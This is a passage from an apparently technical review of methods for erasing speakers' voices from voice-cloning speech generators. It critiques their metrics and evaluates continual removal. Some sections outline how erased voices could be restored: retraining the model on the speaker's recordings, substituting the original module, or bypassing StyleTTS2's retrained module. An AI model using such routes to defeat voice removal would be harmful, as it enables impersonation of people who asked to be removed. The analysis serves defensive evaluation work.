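| Real recordings of the same person | 3.89 | 3.70 |

The score of 1.28 for erased speakers is close to the lowest possible. Listeners clearly heard somebody else, which is better evidence of removal than the verifier's score alone.

The ratings for retained speakers are harder to interpret. Real recordings of the same person scored lower than the clones, which would make no sense if listeners were judging only identity. Listeners were also told to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise. A clone copies all of these from the reference, whereas a second real recording may differ. In Le and colleagues' own listening test, real recordings scored higher than VoiceBox, at 4.01 against 3.71. The teacher-guided model's higher score than the original, 4.67 against 4.47, is therefore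 not evidence that removal improved the copying, especially as the verifier measured a small decline.

The listeners also rated sound quality against the original model's on a scale from −3 to 3. Teacher-guided speech scored −0.02 for retained speakers, virtually no difference, and −0.45 for erased ones. The word error rate had not shown this loss. One possible cause is that the student learned from speech the teacher generated without a reference, which may sound worse to begin with. The drop in quality hardly matters for the erased person, but if the model mistakes a retained speaker for an erased one, that speaker would get both the wrong voice and poorer sound.

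Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Demo Overview*, offer samples from both methods, including some for the speaker from outside the training data.

### A score for randomness

Low similarity doesn't show that the substitute voice varies, so Kim and colleagues introduced a score called spk-ZRF (speaker-zero retrain forgetting). They adapted it from ZRF, a score for classifiers that Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues introduced in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2022). ZRF compares a model's predictions on the removed data with those of a network with random weights. Speech from such a network would be noise, so spk-ZRF uses the teacher's random voices for the comparison instead.

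For each test clip xᵢ and text yᵢ, the student speaks the text with the clip as reference, and the teacher speaks it without one. A speaker verifier turns the two outputs into vectors. The softmax function then turns each vector into a set of positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each entry and dividing by the total. Call the results pᵢ for the student and qᵢ for the teacher. The score is

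spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ)

JSD(p, q) = ½·KL(p ‖ r) + ½·KL(q ‖ r), where r = (p + q)/2

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric, bounded version of KL divergence. A score of 1 would mean that the student's and teacher's vectors always matched. Kim and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of random behaviour and a low score as a sign of a pattern that someone might trace.

| VoiceBox model | spk-ZRF, erased speakers | spk-ZRF, retained speakers |
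|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Selective KL | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Sample-guided | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.871 | 0.857 |

The original model copies the erased speakers closely, which is about as far from random as a cloning model can be, yet it scores 0.846. Teacher-guided unlearning replaces those voices with strangers' voices and scores 0.871, only 0.025 higher on a scale that supposedly runs from 0 to 1.

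Spk-ZRF can change by more than this for reasons unrelated to removal. Retraining VoiceBox without the ten speakers hardly affected how well it copied retained speakers, but their spk-ZRF fell by 0.034. Kim and colleagues' significance test doesn't establish that the methods differ in randomness, because the difference in scores could come from something else.

The F5-TTS results are no more reassuring. When Lee and colleagues used steering to suppress voices, similarity to the erased speakers fell from 0.657 to 0.477, but spk-ZRF rose only from 0.925 to 0.929. The unmodified F5-TTS already scored 0.925 on the erased speakers and 0.908 on the retained ones, a difference about four times as large as the change from steering. The highest spk-ZRF on erased speakers, 0.959, came from a sample-guided model that had mostly lost the ability to copy retained speakers too, with a similarity of 0.290.

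The formula is also flawed because it compares one student voice with one teacher voice at a time and never compares the student's voices with each other. A model that answers every erased speaker with the same stock voice scores one minus the average divergence between that voice and the teacher's random voices. A model that picks its voices at random, with fresh noise, scores the average of that quantity over all possible stock voices. Unless every stock voice scores the same, some must score higher than random selection. The score therefore can't reliably detect a fixed substitute, which is what Kim and colleagues wanted it to do.

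The softmax step also causes confusion because it turns the entries of a speaker vector into probabilities. In Chundawat and colleagues' classifiers, each probability is for a class. The entries of a speaker vector aren't classes, so the resulting "distribution" has no clear meaning, and a verifier that produces larger or smaller numbers will give different scores for the same voices.

For Chundawat and colleagues, the ideal score is that of a model trained without the data to be forgotten, not 1. A classifier that loses its pictures of Boeing aircraft, they argue, should still call most of them aeroplanes. A VoiceBox trained without the erased voices scores 0.846, the same as the original. By this standard, which suits removing data but not removing a voice, the original needed no change and teacher-guided unlearning went too far.

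For voices, a better reference point would be the similarity between two of the teacher's own outputs, both generated from text alone. Kim and colleagues don't report that figure, so we can't tell whether 0.871 is close to fully random. A more direct test would give the model the same clip of an erased voice many times and measure the similarity between the outputs. They should score like recordings of different people if the voices are random, and more like recordings of one person if the model is using a stock voice.

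The best evidence that the voices vary is Kim and colleagues' t-SNE plot of speaker vectors for eight erased and eight retained speakers, which places similar vectors near each other. With the teacher-guided model, outputs for retained speakers cluster around their own references, while those for erased speakers mix together regardless of whose clip the model received. The plot gives only a rough indication of whether the output still depends on the erased speaker.

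### Training the voice back in

Kim and colleagues also tested whether someone with access to the new weights could undo the removal. They continued training the teacher-guided model on recordings of the ten erased speakers. With a fairly large amount of audio per speaker, the model copied those speakers as closely as it had before the removal, but it lost most of its ability to copy anyone else and made more word errors. It did not regain the erased voices when they used much less audio.

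They conclude that the original model is unrecoverable. In their view, the attacker ends up with a new generator for particular voices, which the attacker could have made from some other speech model with enough recordings. This seems right as a description of the weights, but it does little for the erased speakers, because an impersonator needs only one of their voices and doesn't care whether the model can still copy other people's.

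The failed attempt with less audio is more encouraging, since many people have only a little of their speech online. But it is a single attempt, and it doesn't establish how much audio is enough. Kim and colleagues also didn't run the same training on a speech model that had never been through removal, so we can't tell whether the attempt failed because removal made the voice harder to train in or because so little audio wouldn't be enough for any model.

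Teacher-guided unlearning stops people from cloning an erased voice with just a three-second clip. On a hosted service, where users can't change the weights, that may be most of the protection a person needs. Once the weights are public, it stops only those people who are unwilling to gather recordings and train the model on them. If the developer has already published the original model, as with F5-TTS, those people can use the old version, which still copies the erased voices.

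## Removal requests that arrive one after another

The VoiceBox experiments described so far removed all the chosen speakers in a single run, but a provider would get requests one at a time, over months or years. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, applied teacher-guided unlearning to one speaker after another. This method trains the model to produce a random voice when prompted with an erased one. Removing the second speaker brought back the first speaker's voice.

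The CORTIS paper tested successive removal requests on a VoiceBox model trained on LibriHeavy. The requests covered five training speakers in one random order, with about 20 minutes of audio for each. Each run started from the model the previous run produced, and could use recordings of the speaker being removed and of retained speakers, but not of anyone already erased. The paper compared several methods over three requests and tested only its own method, CORTIS, on all five.

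| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | First speaker, after request 2 | First speaker, after request 3 | Second speaker, after request 3 | Retained speakers, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.649 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.582 |
| Sample-guided | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.315 |
| Teacher-guided, with a penalty on weight changes | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
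| Teacher-guided, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.557 |

With plain teacher-guided unlearning, one further request raised similarity to the first speaker from 0.164 to 0.612, about 80 per cent of the way back to the original model's score. The third request brought back the second speaker's voice in the same way. Kim, Kang and colleagues write that earlier speakers "fully" revive. This slightly overstates the result, but 0.612 is an ordinary score for two real recordings of the same person.

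They attribute this to the part of the training that protects retained speakers. Each run trains the model to copy every voice except the newest erased one, with no exception for speakers erased earlier. Because VoiceBox can copy voices it has never trained on, training on retained speakers also restores its ability to copy the erased ones. This explanation seems right, but they didn't test it directly, for example by training an altered model on retained speakers alone, with no new removal.

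Sample-guided unlearning mostly avoided the revival, but only because the model had nearly stopped copying anyone. After three removal requests, the similarity between its output and the retained speakers' voices was 0.315. Kim, Kang and colleagues count a removal as failed if similarity to the erased speaker exceeds 0.32, roughly the highest score between two different people. By that measure, the model had erased the retained speakers too.

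### Choosing which weights may change

CORTIS keeps the teacher-guided loss but restricts which weights can change and in which directions. It chooses the weights by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. The full Fisher matrix also covers pairs of weights. CORTIS uses only the diagonal, which has one number per weight:

F(w) = average of (∂L/∂w)² over the recordings

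Here L is the loss. If F(w) is large, a small change to w has a large effect on the loss for those recordings. The software calculates F for the new speaker, for a sample of retained speakers and for each speaker already erased, and then gives every weight a score:

score = (F for the new speaker + ε) / (largest F among retained and earlier erased speakers + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights both have F = 8 for the new speaker. The first has F of at most 2 for every other speaker and scores 4. The second has F = 16 for a speaker erased last month and scores 0.5. CORTIS trains the 30 per cent of weights with the highest scores and freezes the rest, so it will probably freeze the second weight.

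Kim, Kang and colleagues report that the selections for the five speakers barely overlap. Of the weights selected for either speaker in a pair, 5 to 20 per cent were selected for both. But each selection contains 30 per cent of the network's weights, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 18 per cent, so the upper end of the range is no better than chance. With four or more selections of that size, some overlap is unavoidable.

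### Keeping new updates out of the old directions

Two speakers' removals can change the same weights without conflict if they change them in different directions. During each removal, CORTIS saves the gradient at regular intervals, 66 times in all. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, then reduces these to 40 directions. All the combinations of the saved directions form a subspace, and CORTIS makes each later update orthogonal to it, meaning at right angles to every direction in it. If δ is the update and the columns of U are the saved directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then the software replaces δ with

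δ − U Uᵀ δ

The second term is the part of the update that lies in the subspace.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the first removal moved them two units in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6). The second removal requires the update δ = (−3, 1).

1. The dot product u · δ = 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = −1, so the update would go one unit backwards along u and undo half of the first removal.
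2. The part of the update along u is −1 × u = (−0.6, −0.8).
3. Subtracting it leaves (−3, 1) − (−0.6, −0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8).
4. The new update has a dot product of 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.8 × 1.8 = 0 with u.

The weights end up at (−1.2, 3.4), still two units along u. The second removal makes most of the change it needed, because its update shrinks only from 3.16 units to 3.

This protects the earlier removal only approximately. For a very small update, the change in the first speaker's loss is the dot product of the update and that loss's gradient. This product is zero if the saved directions include the gradient. But the gradient changes as the weights move, so larger updates can still affect the loss. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning*, which applies the same idea to language models, claims only to limit "first-order changes" to earlier removals.

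### Results over five requests

| After request | Highest similarity to any erased speaker | Similarity to retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.527 |

No erased voice came back. The word error rate for retained speakers stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 per cent, compared with 2.1 for the original model.

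This harmed retained voices more than Kim, Kang and colleagues suggest when they call the quality "competitive". Similarity to the retained speakers fell by 19 per cent over five requests. Removing ten speakers at once with teacher-guided unlearning reduced it by less than 3 per cent, but that run took 145,000 steps, against about 14,000 for the five requests, so the model had more time to recover. Kim, Kang and colleagues count a retained voice as lost only when similarity falls below 0.46, so similarity could drop by more than a quarter from the original model's level and the voice would still count as retained.

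Part of CORTIS's advantage over teacher-guided unlearning may come from shorter training. After the first request, CORTIS trains for 1,000 steps at a low learning rate. The teacher-guided runs had ten times as many steps at ten times the peak rate, which gave them far more opportunity to undo earlier removals. Kim, Kang and colleagues don't report a teacher-guided run on the short schedule. When they ran CORTIS without the projection, the scores for the first two speakers had risen to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request, so the projection seems to help. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of weights and how much from the schedule.

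The scores for retained speakers are also noisy. When Kim, Kang and colleagues saved 20, 30 or 40 directions per speaker, similarity to retained speakers after three requests was 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557. There is no obvious reason for 30 to be worse than both 20 and 40, so a difference of almost 0.1 may be chance. They generated each test clip three times, but this doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

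The five voices were easy to tell apart, with similarity scores from −0.12 to 0.23. Removal requests from two siblings, whose voices may sound alike, would be a harder test. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not try other removal orders or other generators, or study whether an attacker could recover the voices.

### Successive removals in image generators

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found nearly the opposite failure. They removed 12 artistic styles, and in another test 12 kinds of object, one at a time from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The erased concepts mostly stayed erased, but the model lost its ability to draw other things. They trace this to drift, the distance between the current weights θₙ and the original weights θ₀:

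drift = ‖θₙ − θ₀‖

Drift grew rapidly when concepts were removed one after another. It stayed almost constant when each new request was handled by going back to the original model and removing all the concepts so far together. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because successive removals still caused much more drift when both approaches had used 2,100 steps for six concepts.

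Drift may explain why VoiceBox gets worse at copying retained speakers, but it doesn't explain why an erased voice returns. The model can copy everyone with its original weights, so moving closer to those weights could bring an erased voice back. Kim, Kang and colleagues tried penalising weight changes and training only the most relevant weights, two remedies Lee, Mai and colleagues had used against drift, but neither kept the first speaker erased.

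Image generators can also retain concepts after repeated removals, even when the method protects the rest of the model well. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, DUGE, and found that its average success rate at erasing concepts fell from 96 per cent after one removal to 74 per cent after ten. The average doesn't show whether earlier concepts returned or later ones were never erased.

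The longest test is in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which removed 100 celebrities from an image generator one at a time. Its method also projects new updates away from earlier ones. The share of pictures in which an image-recognition model identified the celebrity fell from 88 to 3.5 per cent for those erased, and from 70.6 to 65.9 per cent for those retained. On a later version of Stable Diffusion, though, the recognition model still identified the erased celebrities in 34.2 per cent of pictures. The result is encouraging for CORTIS, but a celebrity's name reaches the image generator as nearly the same text every time, whereas a voice can arrive in many different clips.

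### A provider with a request every week

A provider that repeats teacher-guided unlearning every week would probably bring back the voice it removed the week before. With CORTIS, each request after the first takes about 3.5 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 29 hours for teacher-guided unlearning, so the computing is manageable. However, the evidence covers only the first five weeks.

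Disk space is unlikely to be a problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues estimate that each direction covers about 30 million weights, so the 40 directions for each speaker take up about 4.8 gigabytes, or 250 gigabytes for a year of weekly requests. The time each projection takes is a greater concern, and CORTIS keeps it constant by merging all the saved directions into a set of fixed size. But CORTIS has already made each speaker's directions orthogonal to everyone else's, so they have no overlap to merge. Once the set is full, it can only keep the directions with the strongest gradients and drop the others, which removes protection from the speakers who depend on them. A year of weekly requests would produce 2,080 directions, compared with at most 200 in the experiments.

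CORTIS lets the provider delete an erased speaker's recordings, but the provider has to keep the Fisher values and directions calculated from them. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it stores separate models derived from each person's recordings, and the same objection could apply to CORTIS. They also object that the rival needs the original pre-trained model, which can still clone everybody, yet they describe the teacher that makes CORTIS's random voices as that same model. The provider could perhaps use the model produced by the previous removal as the teacher, as George and colleagues do with images, but nobody has tried this with VoiceBox.

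The alternative is to keep everyone's recordings and, at each request, remove all the speakers again from the original model. Kim, Kang and colleagues report that this takes 87.5 hours for three speakers. If the time kept growing at that rate, each run would take more than a week from the sixth request onwards. That may be too pessimistic, since the VoiceBox trained on LibriTTS needed only 10,000 steps to remove ten speakers together, the same number that Kim, Kang and colleagues allow for one. But that short run harmed retained speakers more than the 145,000-step run did. The provider could also collect requests and process them monthly, but people would be unprotected while they wait. Removing large groups also causes crowding, as Lertpetchpun and colleagues found with StyleTTS2.

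Keeping the recordings would defeat the purpose for someone who wants their data deleted. Someone who mainly fears impersonation might agree to it, and the provider should at least ask to keep a short clip, because without one it can't check whether the model can generate that person's voice again.

It would need to run that check after other updates as well as after removals. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning can bring back concepts erased from image generators, and that with one removal method the effect grew sharply with the number of concepts erased. If VoiceBox behaves the same way, an update meant only to improve its pronunciation could let it clone erased speakers again.

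## Removing 1, 15 and 100 speakers from StyleTTS2

A provider that handles removal requests in batches needs a method that works on large groups. *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2026) tested removing 1, 15 and 100 speakers from the speech generator StyleTTS2. It is another version of the University of Southern California study cited above as Lertpetchpun and colleagues, with a different title and order of lead authors. The best methods partly suppressed up to 15 voices, but with 100, the model copied removed and retained speakers almost equally well.

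### Retraining the module that chooses the style

*StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) builds its generator around a style vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes everything about the speech except the words. Two style encoders compute this vector from the reference recording. A diffusion module then uses the vector and the text to produce a new style vector that suits the text. The networks that set timing, pitch and sound all use the new vector.

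Diffusion is a close relative of flow matching and also turns noise into a finished sample in steps. During training, the software adds noise to a style vector and the module has to recover the clean one. If s is the clean vector, c the vector of the reference recording, ξ random noise and σ its strength, training minimises

‖ K(s + σξ; text, c, σ) − s ‖²

with a weight that depends on σ. K is the denoising network, a transformer with only three layers.

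Trachu and colleagues froze everything except this module, to protect the model's other abilities, and trained it for 60,000 steps. Each training example works as follows:

1. The software picks a recording of a retained speaker.
2. It computes a target style vector from that recording.
3. Half the time, it gives the module the retained speaker's recording as the reference. The other half, it substitutes a recording of an erased speaker.
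4. The module has to produce the same target in both cases.

The module therefore learns to copy the voices of retained speakers and, when given an erased speaker's voice, to produce that of a randomly chosen retained speaker. This substitute imitates a real person, whereas in the VoiceBox experiments it was an invented voice generated by the teacher model.

The two main methods differ in step 2. In the teacher-guided version, a frozen copy of the original diffusion module generates the target. In the encoder-guided version, the target comes from the style encoder, as it does in StyleTTS2's original training. Trachu and colleagues expected the encoder's targets to be cleaner, because a student that imitates a teacher of the same size also learns the teacher's errors. Consistent with this, similarity to retained speakers after 15 others were erased was 0.87 with the encoder's targets, the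 same as before removal, and 0.81 with the teacher's.

### Pushing away from the erased voice

Neither version penalises the module for sounding like the erased speaker. Trachu and colleagues also tried adding a triplet loss, which does:

triplet loss = max(‖x − a‖² − ‖x − n‖² + β, 0)

Here x is the module's output, a is the target from a retained speaker, n is a style vector from an erased speaker, and β is a margin, set to 0.3. The software applies this loss only when the reference comes from an erased speaker. Suppose the squared distance from x to a is 0.5 and from x to n is 0.4. The loss is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4. If training moves x so that these distances become 0.2 and 0.7, the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero.

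Because the loss can't go below zero, training has a stopping point, which the negative gradient method lacked. It can still overshoot. Multiplying out the squares gives

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − n‖² = 2x·(n − a) + ‖a‖² − ‖n‖²

The x² terms cancel, so the loss pushes x in the direction from n to a with constant force until the loss reaches zero, even after x has passed a. If the two voices are less than about 0.55 apart (the square root of 0.3), the loss penalises even an output that matches the target exactly. Trachu and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes style vectors outside the range of natural speech, where the decoder handles them badly. The formula allows this, but how often it happens depends on the distance between the style vectors.

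### Measuring the separation between two groups

Trachu and colleagues use the AUC to measure how much the similarity scores of erased and retained speakers overlap, which average similarity doesn't show. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as a threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker is more similar to its reference than a randomly chosen output for an erased speaker is to its own. A value of 0.5 means that the two groups score alike, and 1 means that their scores don't overlap.

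If three retained outputs have similarities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80, and three erased outputs have similarities of 0.84, 0.75 and 0.70, there are nine pairs of one retained and one erased output. The first two retained outputs have higher similarities than all three erased ones, and the third has a higher similarity than two of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

The speakers in the main experiment come from LibriTTS, the audiobook collection that Li and colleagues trained the model on. The perfect filter in the table is the control mentioned earlier, which replaces every erased speaker's recording with a retained speaker's.

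| Method | AUC, 1 speaker | AUC, 15 | AUC, 100 | Similarity to erased, 1 speaker | Similarity to erased, 15 | Similarity to erased, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Teacher-guided with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
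| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The perfect filter never outputs an erased voice, but it reaches only about 0.9 because some unrelated speakers score higher than some poor clones. A method that replaces erased voices with ordinary ones is unlikely to do much better.

Encoder-guided training with the triplet loss reached an AUC of 0.95 for one speaker, seemingly the best result in the study, but a distorted voice also scores as successful removal on this measure. The output's similarity to the erased speaker was 0.48, far below the 0.63 that a different person scores, so it is probably not an ordinary human voice. Adding the triplet loss also raised the word error rate for the erased speaker from 3.00 to 7.86 per cent and lowered an automatic naturalness score from 4.29 to 3.38 out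 of 5.

The AUC also combines how well a model removes the erased speakers with how well it still copies the retained ones. With 15 speakers erased, the teacher-guided model sounded slightly less like them than the encoder-guided model did, but its AUC was 0.11 lower because it copied retained speakers worse.

### How much of the voice remains

Without the triplet loss, removing one speaker lowered similarity from 0.88 to 0.77. The perfect filter lowered it to 0.63, so training covered about 44 per cent of the distance to a different voice. Teacher-guided unlearning covered about 87 per cent for ten speakers on VoiceBox. This comparison is rough because the verifiers differ, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox's whole speech network rather than one small module.

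Trachu and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They count any voice with a similarity below the verifier's default threshold of 0.86 as a different speaker, and describe the methods as "effectively neutralizing target voice cloning". That default comes from sample code on the verifier's documentation page, Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*, where a comment warns that the best value depends on the dataset. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which also uses WavLM speaker vectors, reports a similarity of 0.605 for two strangers and 0.853 for two clips of the same person. If the verifier is the same, as seems likely from the similar numbers, 0.77 is closer to the same person than to a stranger. Only a listening test could show whether a voice at 0.77 would fool anyone, and Trachu and colleagues didn't run one.

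### Why 100 speakers are harder

Similarity to the erased voices fell slightly with both main methods when the number of removed speakers rose from 1 to 15. The one-speaker result depends on which speaker the software happened to pick, so small differences between these two settings mean little.

With 100 speakers removed, the encoder-guided model scored 0.81 on erased speakers and 0.83 on retained ones. The teacher-guided model scored 0.78 and 0.79. Both models had become somewhat worse at copying all speakers, and they copied the erased speakers almost as well as the retained ones.

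Trachu and colleagues attribute this to crowding in the space of voices. As more speakers are erased, more of them lie close to retained speakers, so the module can't learn to treat the two groups differently. This is plausible because LibriTTS has only 1,151 training speakers. Erasing 100 leaves about ten retained speakers for every erased one, and some of those retained will sound like an erased speaker.

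The experiment doesn't isolate crowding, though. The number of training steps and the share of erased references appear to have stayed fixed, so a longer list gave each erased speaker less training. A single speaker got the equivalent of 30,000 steps, each of 15 got 2,000, and each of 100 got 300. A three-layer module may also be too small to recognise 100 voices. A longer run would test the first explanation, and a larger module would test the second. Trachu and colleagues could test crowding itself by comparing the removal of 15 speakers who sound alike with the removal of 15 who don't.

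They also use crowding to explain why the triplet loss helps less with longer lists, since pushing an output away from one erased voice may push it towards another. That fits the smaller benefit with 15 or 100 speakers than with one, but not the larger benefit with 100 than with 15. The triplet loss lowered the encoder-guided model's similarity to erased speakers by 0.03 with 15 speakers and by 0.09 with 100. With 100, it also lowered similarity to retained speakers, from 0.83 to 0.78.

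### Forget Set Similarity

A model could avoid one erased voice by switching to another. If a user submits a clip of Alice and the model answers in the voice of Bob, who has also asked for removal, similarity to the reference is low but Bob has a complaint. Trachu and colleagues introduce Forget Set Similarity to detect this. It compares an output y with all N erased speakers and reports two numbers:

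average = (1/N) Σ similarity(y, speaker i)

maximum = the largest similarity(y, speaker i)

Suppose the list contains Alice, Bob and Carol, and an output scores 0.62, 0.88 and 0.66 against them. The maximum of 0.88 suggests that the model has used Bob's voice, although the average of 0.72 looks harmless.

| Method | Average, 15 speakers | Maximum, 15 | Average, 100 | Maximum, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
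| Original model | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Perfect filter | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The average similarity can't be used to detect removal, because the reference speaker supplies only one of the N comparisons. Cutting that one similarity from 0.88 to 0.63 lowers the average by less than 0.02 with 15 speakers and by 0.0025 with 100. With 15 speakers, the original model, which clones all of them, even gets a better score than the perfect filter, which clones none.

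The maximum can't measure leakage, because it is the same for the original model, which clones everybody on the list, and the perfect filter, which clones nobody on it. Both score 0.91 for 15 speakers and 0.94 for 100. The filter always starts from a retained speaker's recording, so no erased voice reaches its output. Trachu and colleagues still put more weight on the maximum, and take its high values as a sign that the trained models leak erased voices.

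The more likely explanation is that a longer list has a greater chance of including someone who sounds close. Suppose each stranger independently has a 1 per cent chance of scoring above some high level. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 per cent, for a list of 15 people, and 63 per cent for a list of 100. The maximum score therefore rises with the length of the list, as it does for the filter, even if the generator doesn't change.

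Research on voice-based security has measured this effect. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) defined a worst-case false alarm rate, which is how often a verifier accepts an impostor whom an attacker has picked from N strangers for sounding most like the target. *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a verifier that wrongly accepts about 1 per cent of random strangers would accept the closest of 100,000 about half the time. It extrapolated this figure from tests on groups of up to 1,000.

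A verifier can also match a clone to the wrong person. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, compared clones with enrolled Japanese voice actors, drawn from a collection of 1,168. With a general English verifier, about half the clones of people who were not enrolled scored above the threshold for at least one enrolled actor. A verifier trained on Japanese voice actors reduced this to between 1.5 and 10 per cent. Voice actors' trained voices are unusually similar, so the rate for audiobook readers may be lower, but the size of the improvement suggests that much of the apparent similarity comes from the verifier. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) notes more generally that one person's recordings produce a range of vectors, which can overlap with another person's.

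The maximum would be more informative as a difference from the perfect filter's maximum. Teacher-guided training with 100 speakers exceeds the filter's by only 0.01, which is little evidence that the voices remain. Their similarity to their own references is better evidence, at 0.78 to 0.81 without the triplet loss, compared with 0.64 for the filter.

Someone on the list might still object to any output that sounds like them, whoever supplied the reference audio. That demand makes sense, but to meet it for 100 people, a generator would have to avoid every voice close to any of theirs, including the voices of people who want to use the generator.

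### Speakers the model had never heard

Trachu and colleagues drew their main lists of speakers to remove from the training speakers because they expected those voices to be harder to suppress. They then repeated the removal with unseen speakers, whose recordings they used only at the removal stage, and compared the AUCs.

| Method | Seen, 1 speaker | Unseen, 1 | Seen, 15 | Unseen, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
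| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The AUC was higher for unseen speakers with every training method. Trachu and colleagues suggest that unseen voices are easier to remove because the model learned seen voices directly but reproduces unseen ones only by generalising.

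The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The one-speaker columns compare only two people, and the original model already copied the unseen speaker slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.59 before any removal. With 15 speakers, similarity to the erased voices was almost the same for seen and unseen speakers, at 0.72 and 0.73 with the teacher's targets and 0.74 for both with the encoder's. The higher teacher-guided AUC for unseen speakers seems to come from less damage to retained voices. The triplet loss lowered similarity more for unseen speakers (0.65) than for seen ones (0.71), but the word error rate for unseen speakers reached 18.17 per cent.

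A safer conclusion is that speakers outside the training data are no harder to remove than speakers in it. Lee and colleagues likewise report that steering suppresses both groups in F5-TTS.

### One generator, one verifier and no attacker

Trachu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one generator on one speech collection with one verifier, that no listeners judged the results, and that nobody tried to recover the removed voices. StyleTTS2 is also only modestly good at cloning voices by current standards. Li and colleagues trained it on 245 hours of speech, compared with 60,000 for VALL-E, and their listeners judged its copies less similar to the speaker than VALL-E's.

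The verifier isn't independent of the generator either, because it builds on WavLM-base-plus, a speech network that Li and colleagues used to train StyleTTS2. They rewarded StyleTTS2 for speech that the network couldn't distinguish from real recordings. This doesn't show that the similarity scores are wrong, but a verifier built on a different network would be a better check.

The missing attack matters most, because Trachu and colleagues reject filters that anyone with the weights can bypass, and their own methods look open to the same objection. They change only the diffusion module, so the style encoder still turns an erased speaker's clip into a vector that describes the voice, and the decoder can still generate speech from that vector, as it learned to do in its original training by rebuilding recordings from the encoder's output. A user could skip the diffusion module and connect the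 encoder to the decoder. A user could also replace the retrained module with the publicly available original, which would restore cloning completely, with no training and no recordings beyond the usual short clip.

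## Where a voice is carried inside codec-token and flow-matching models

Retraining one module of StyleTTS2 left other parts of the generator able to carry an erased voice from the reference recording to the output. A developer who wants to prevent this first has to find every part that carries the voice. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier, to identify the speaker from the network's activations. Another is to change the activations and measure whether the voice changes. The two methods disagreed in one layer of the speech generator VoxCPM2, where a probe picked the right speaker out of 30 in 97 per cent of cases, but replacing one speaker's activations with another's did not change the voice.

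### Codec levels

The tokens in VALL-E and MusicGen come from residual quantisation, in which each level encodes what the previous levels missed. If z is the vector that the codec computes for one frame, then

r₁ = z

qₖ = the entry in table k closest to rₖ

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

and the decoder works from the sum q₁ + q₂ + … Suppose z is the single number 7.3 and the first table contains 0, 5 and 10. The first level stores 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second table contains −2, 0 and 2, the second level stores 2, which leaves 0.3 for the third.

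This procedure doesn't reserve a level for the voice, so which levels carry it depends on how the developers trained the codec. In VALL-E's codec, the early levels carry it, according to Wang and colleagues. The developers of another codec, SpeechTokenizer, trained the first level to match HuBERT, a speech network whose tokens mostly represent speech sounds, and left the voice to the later levels.

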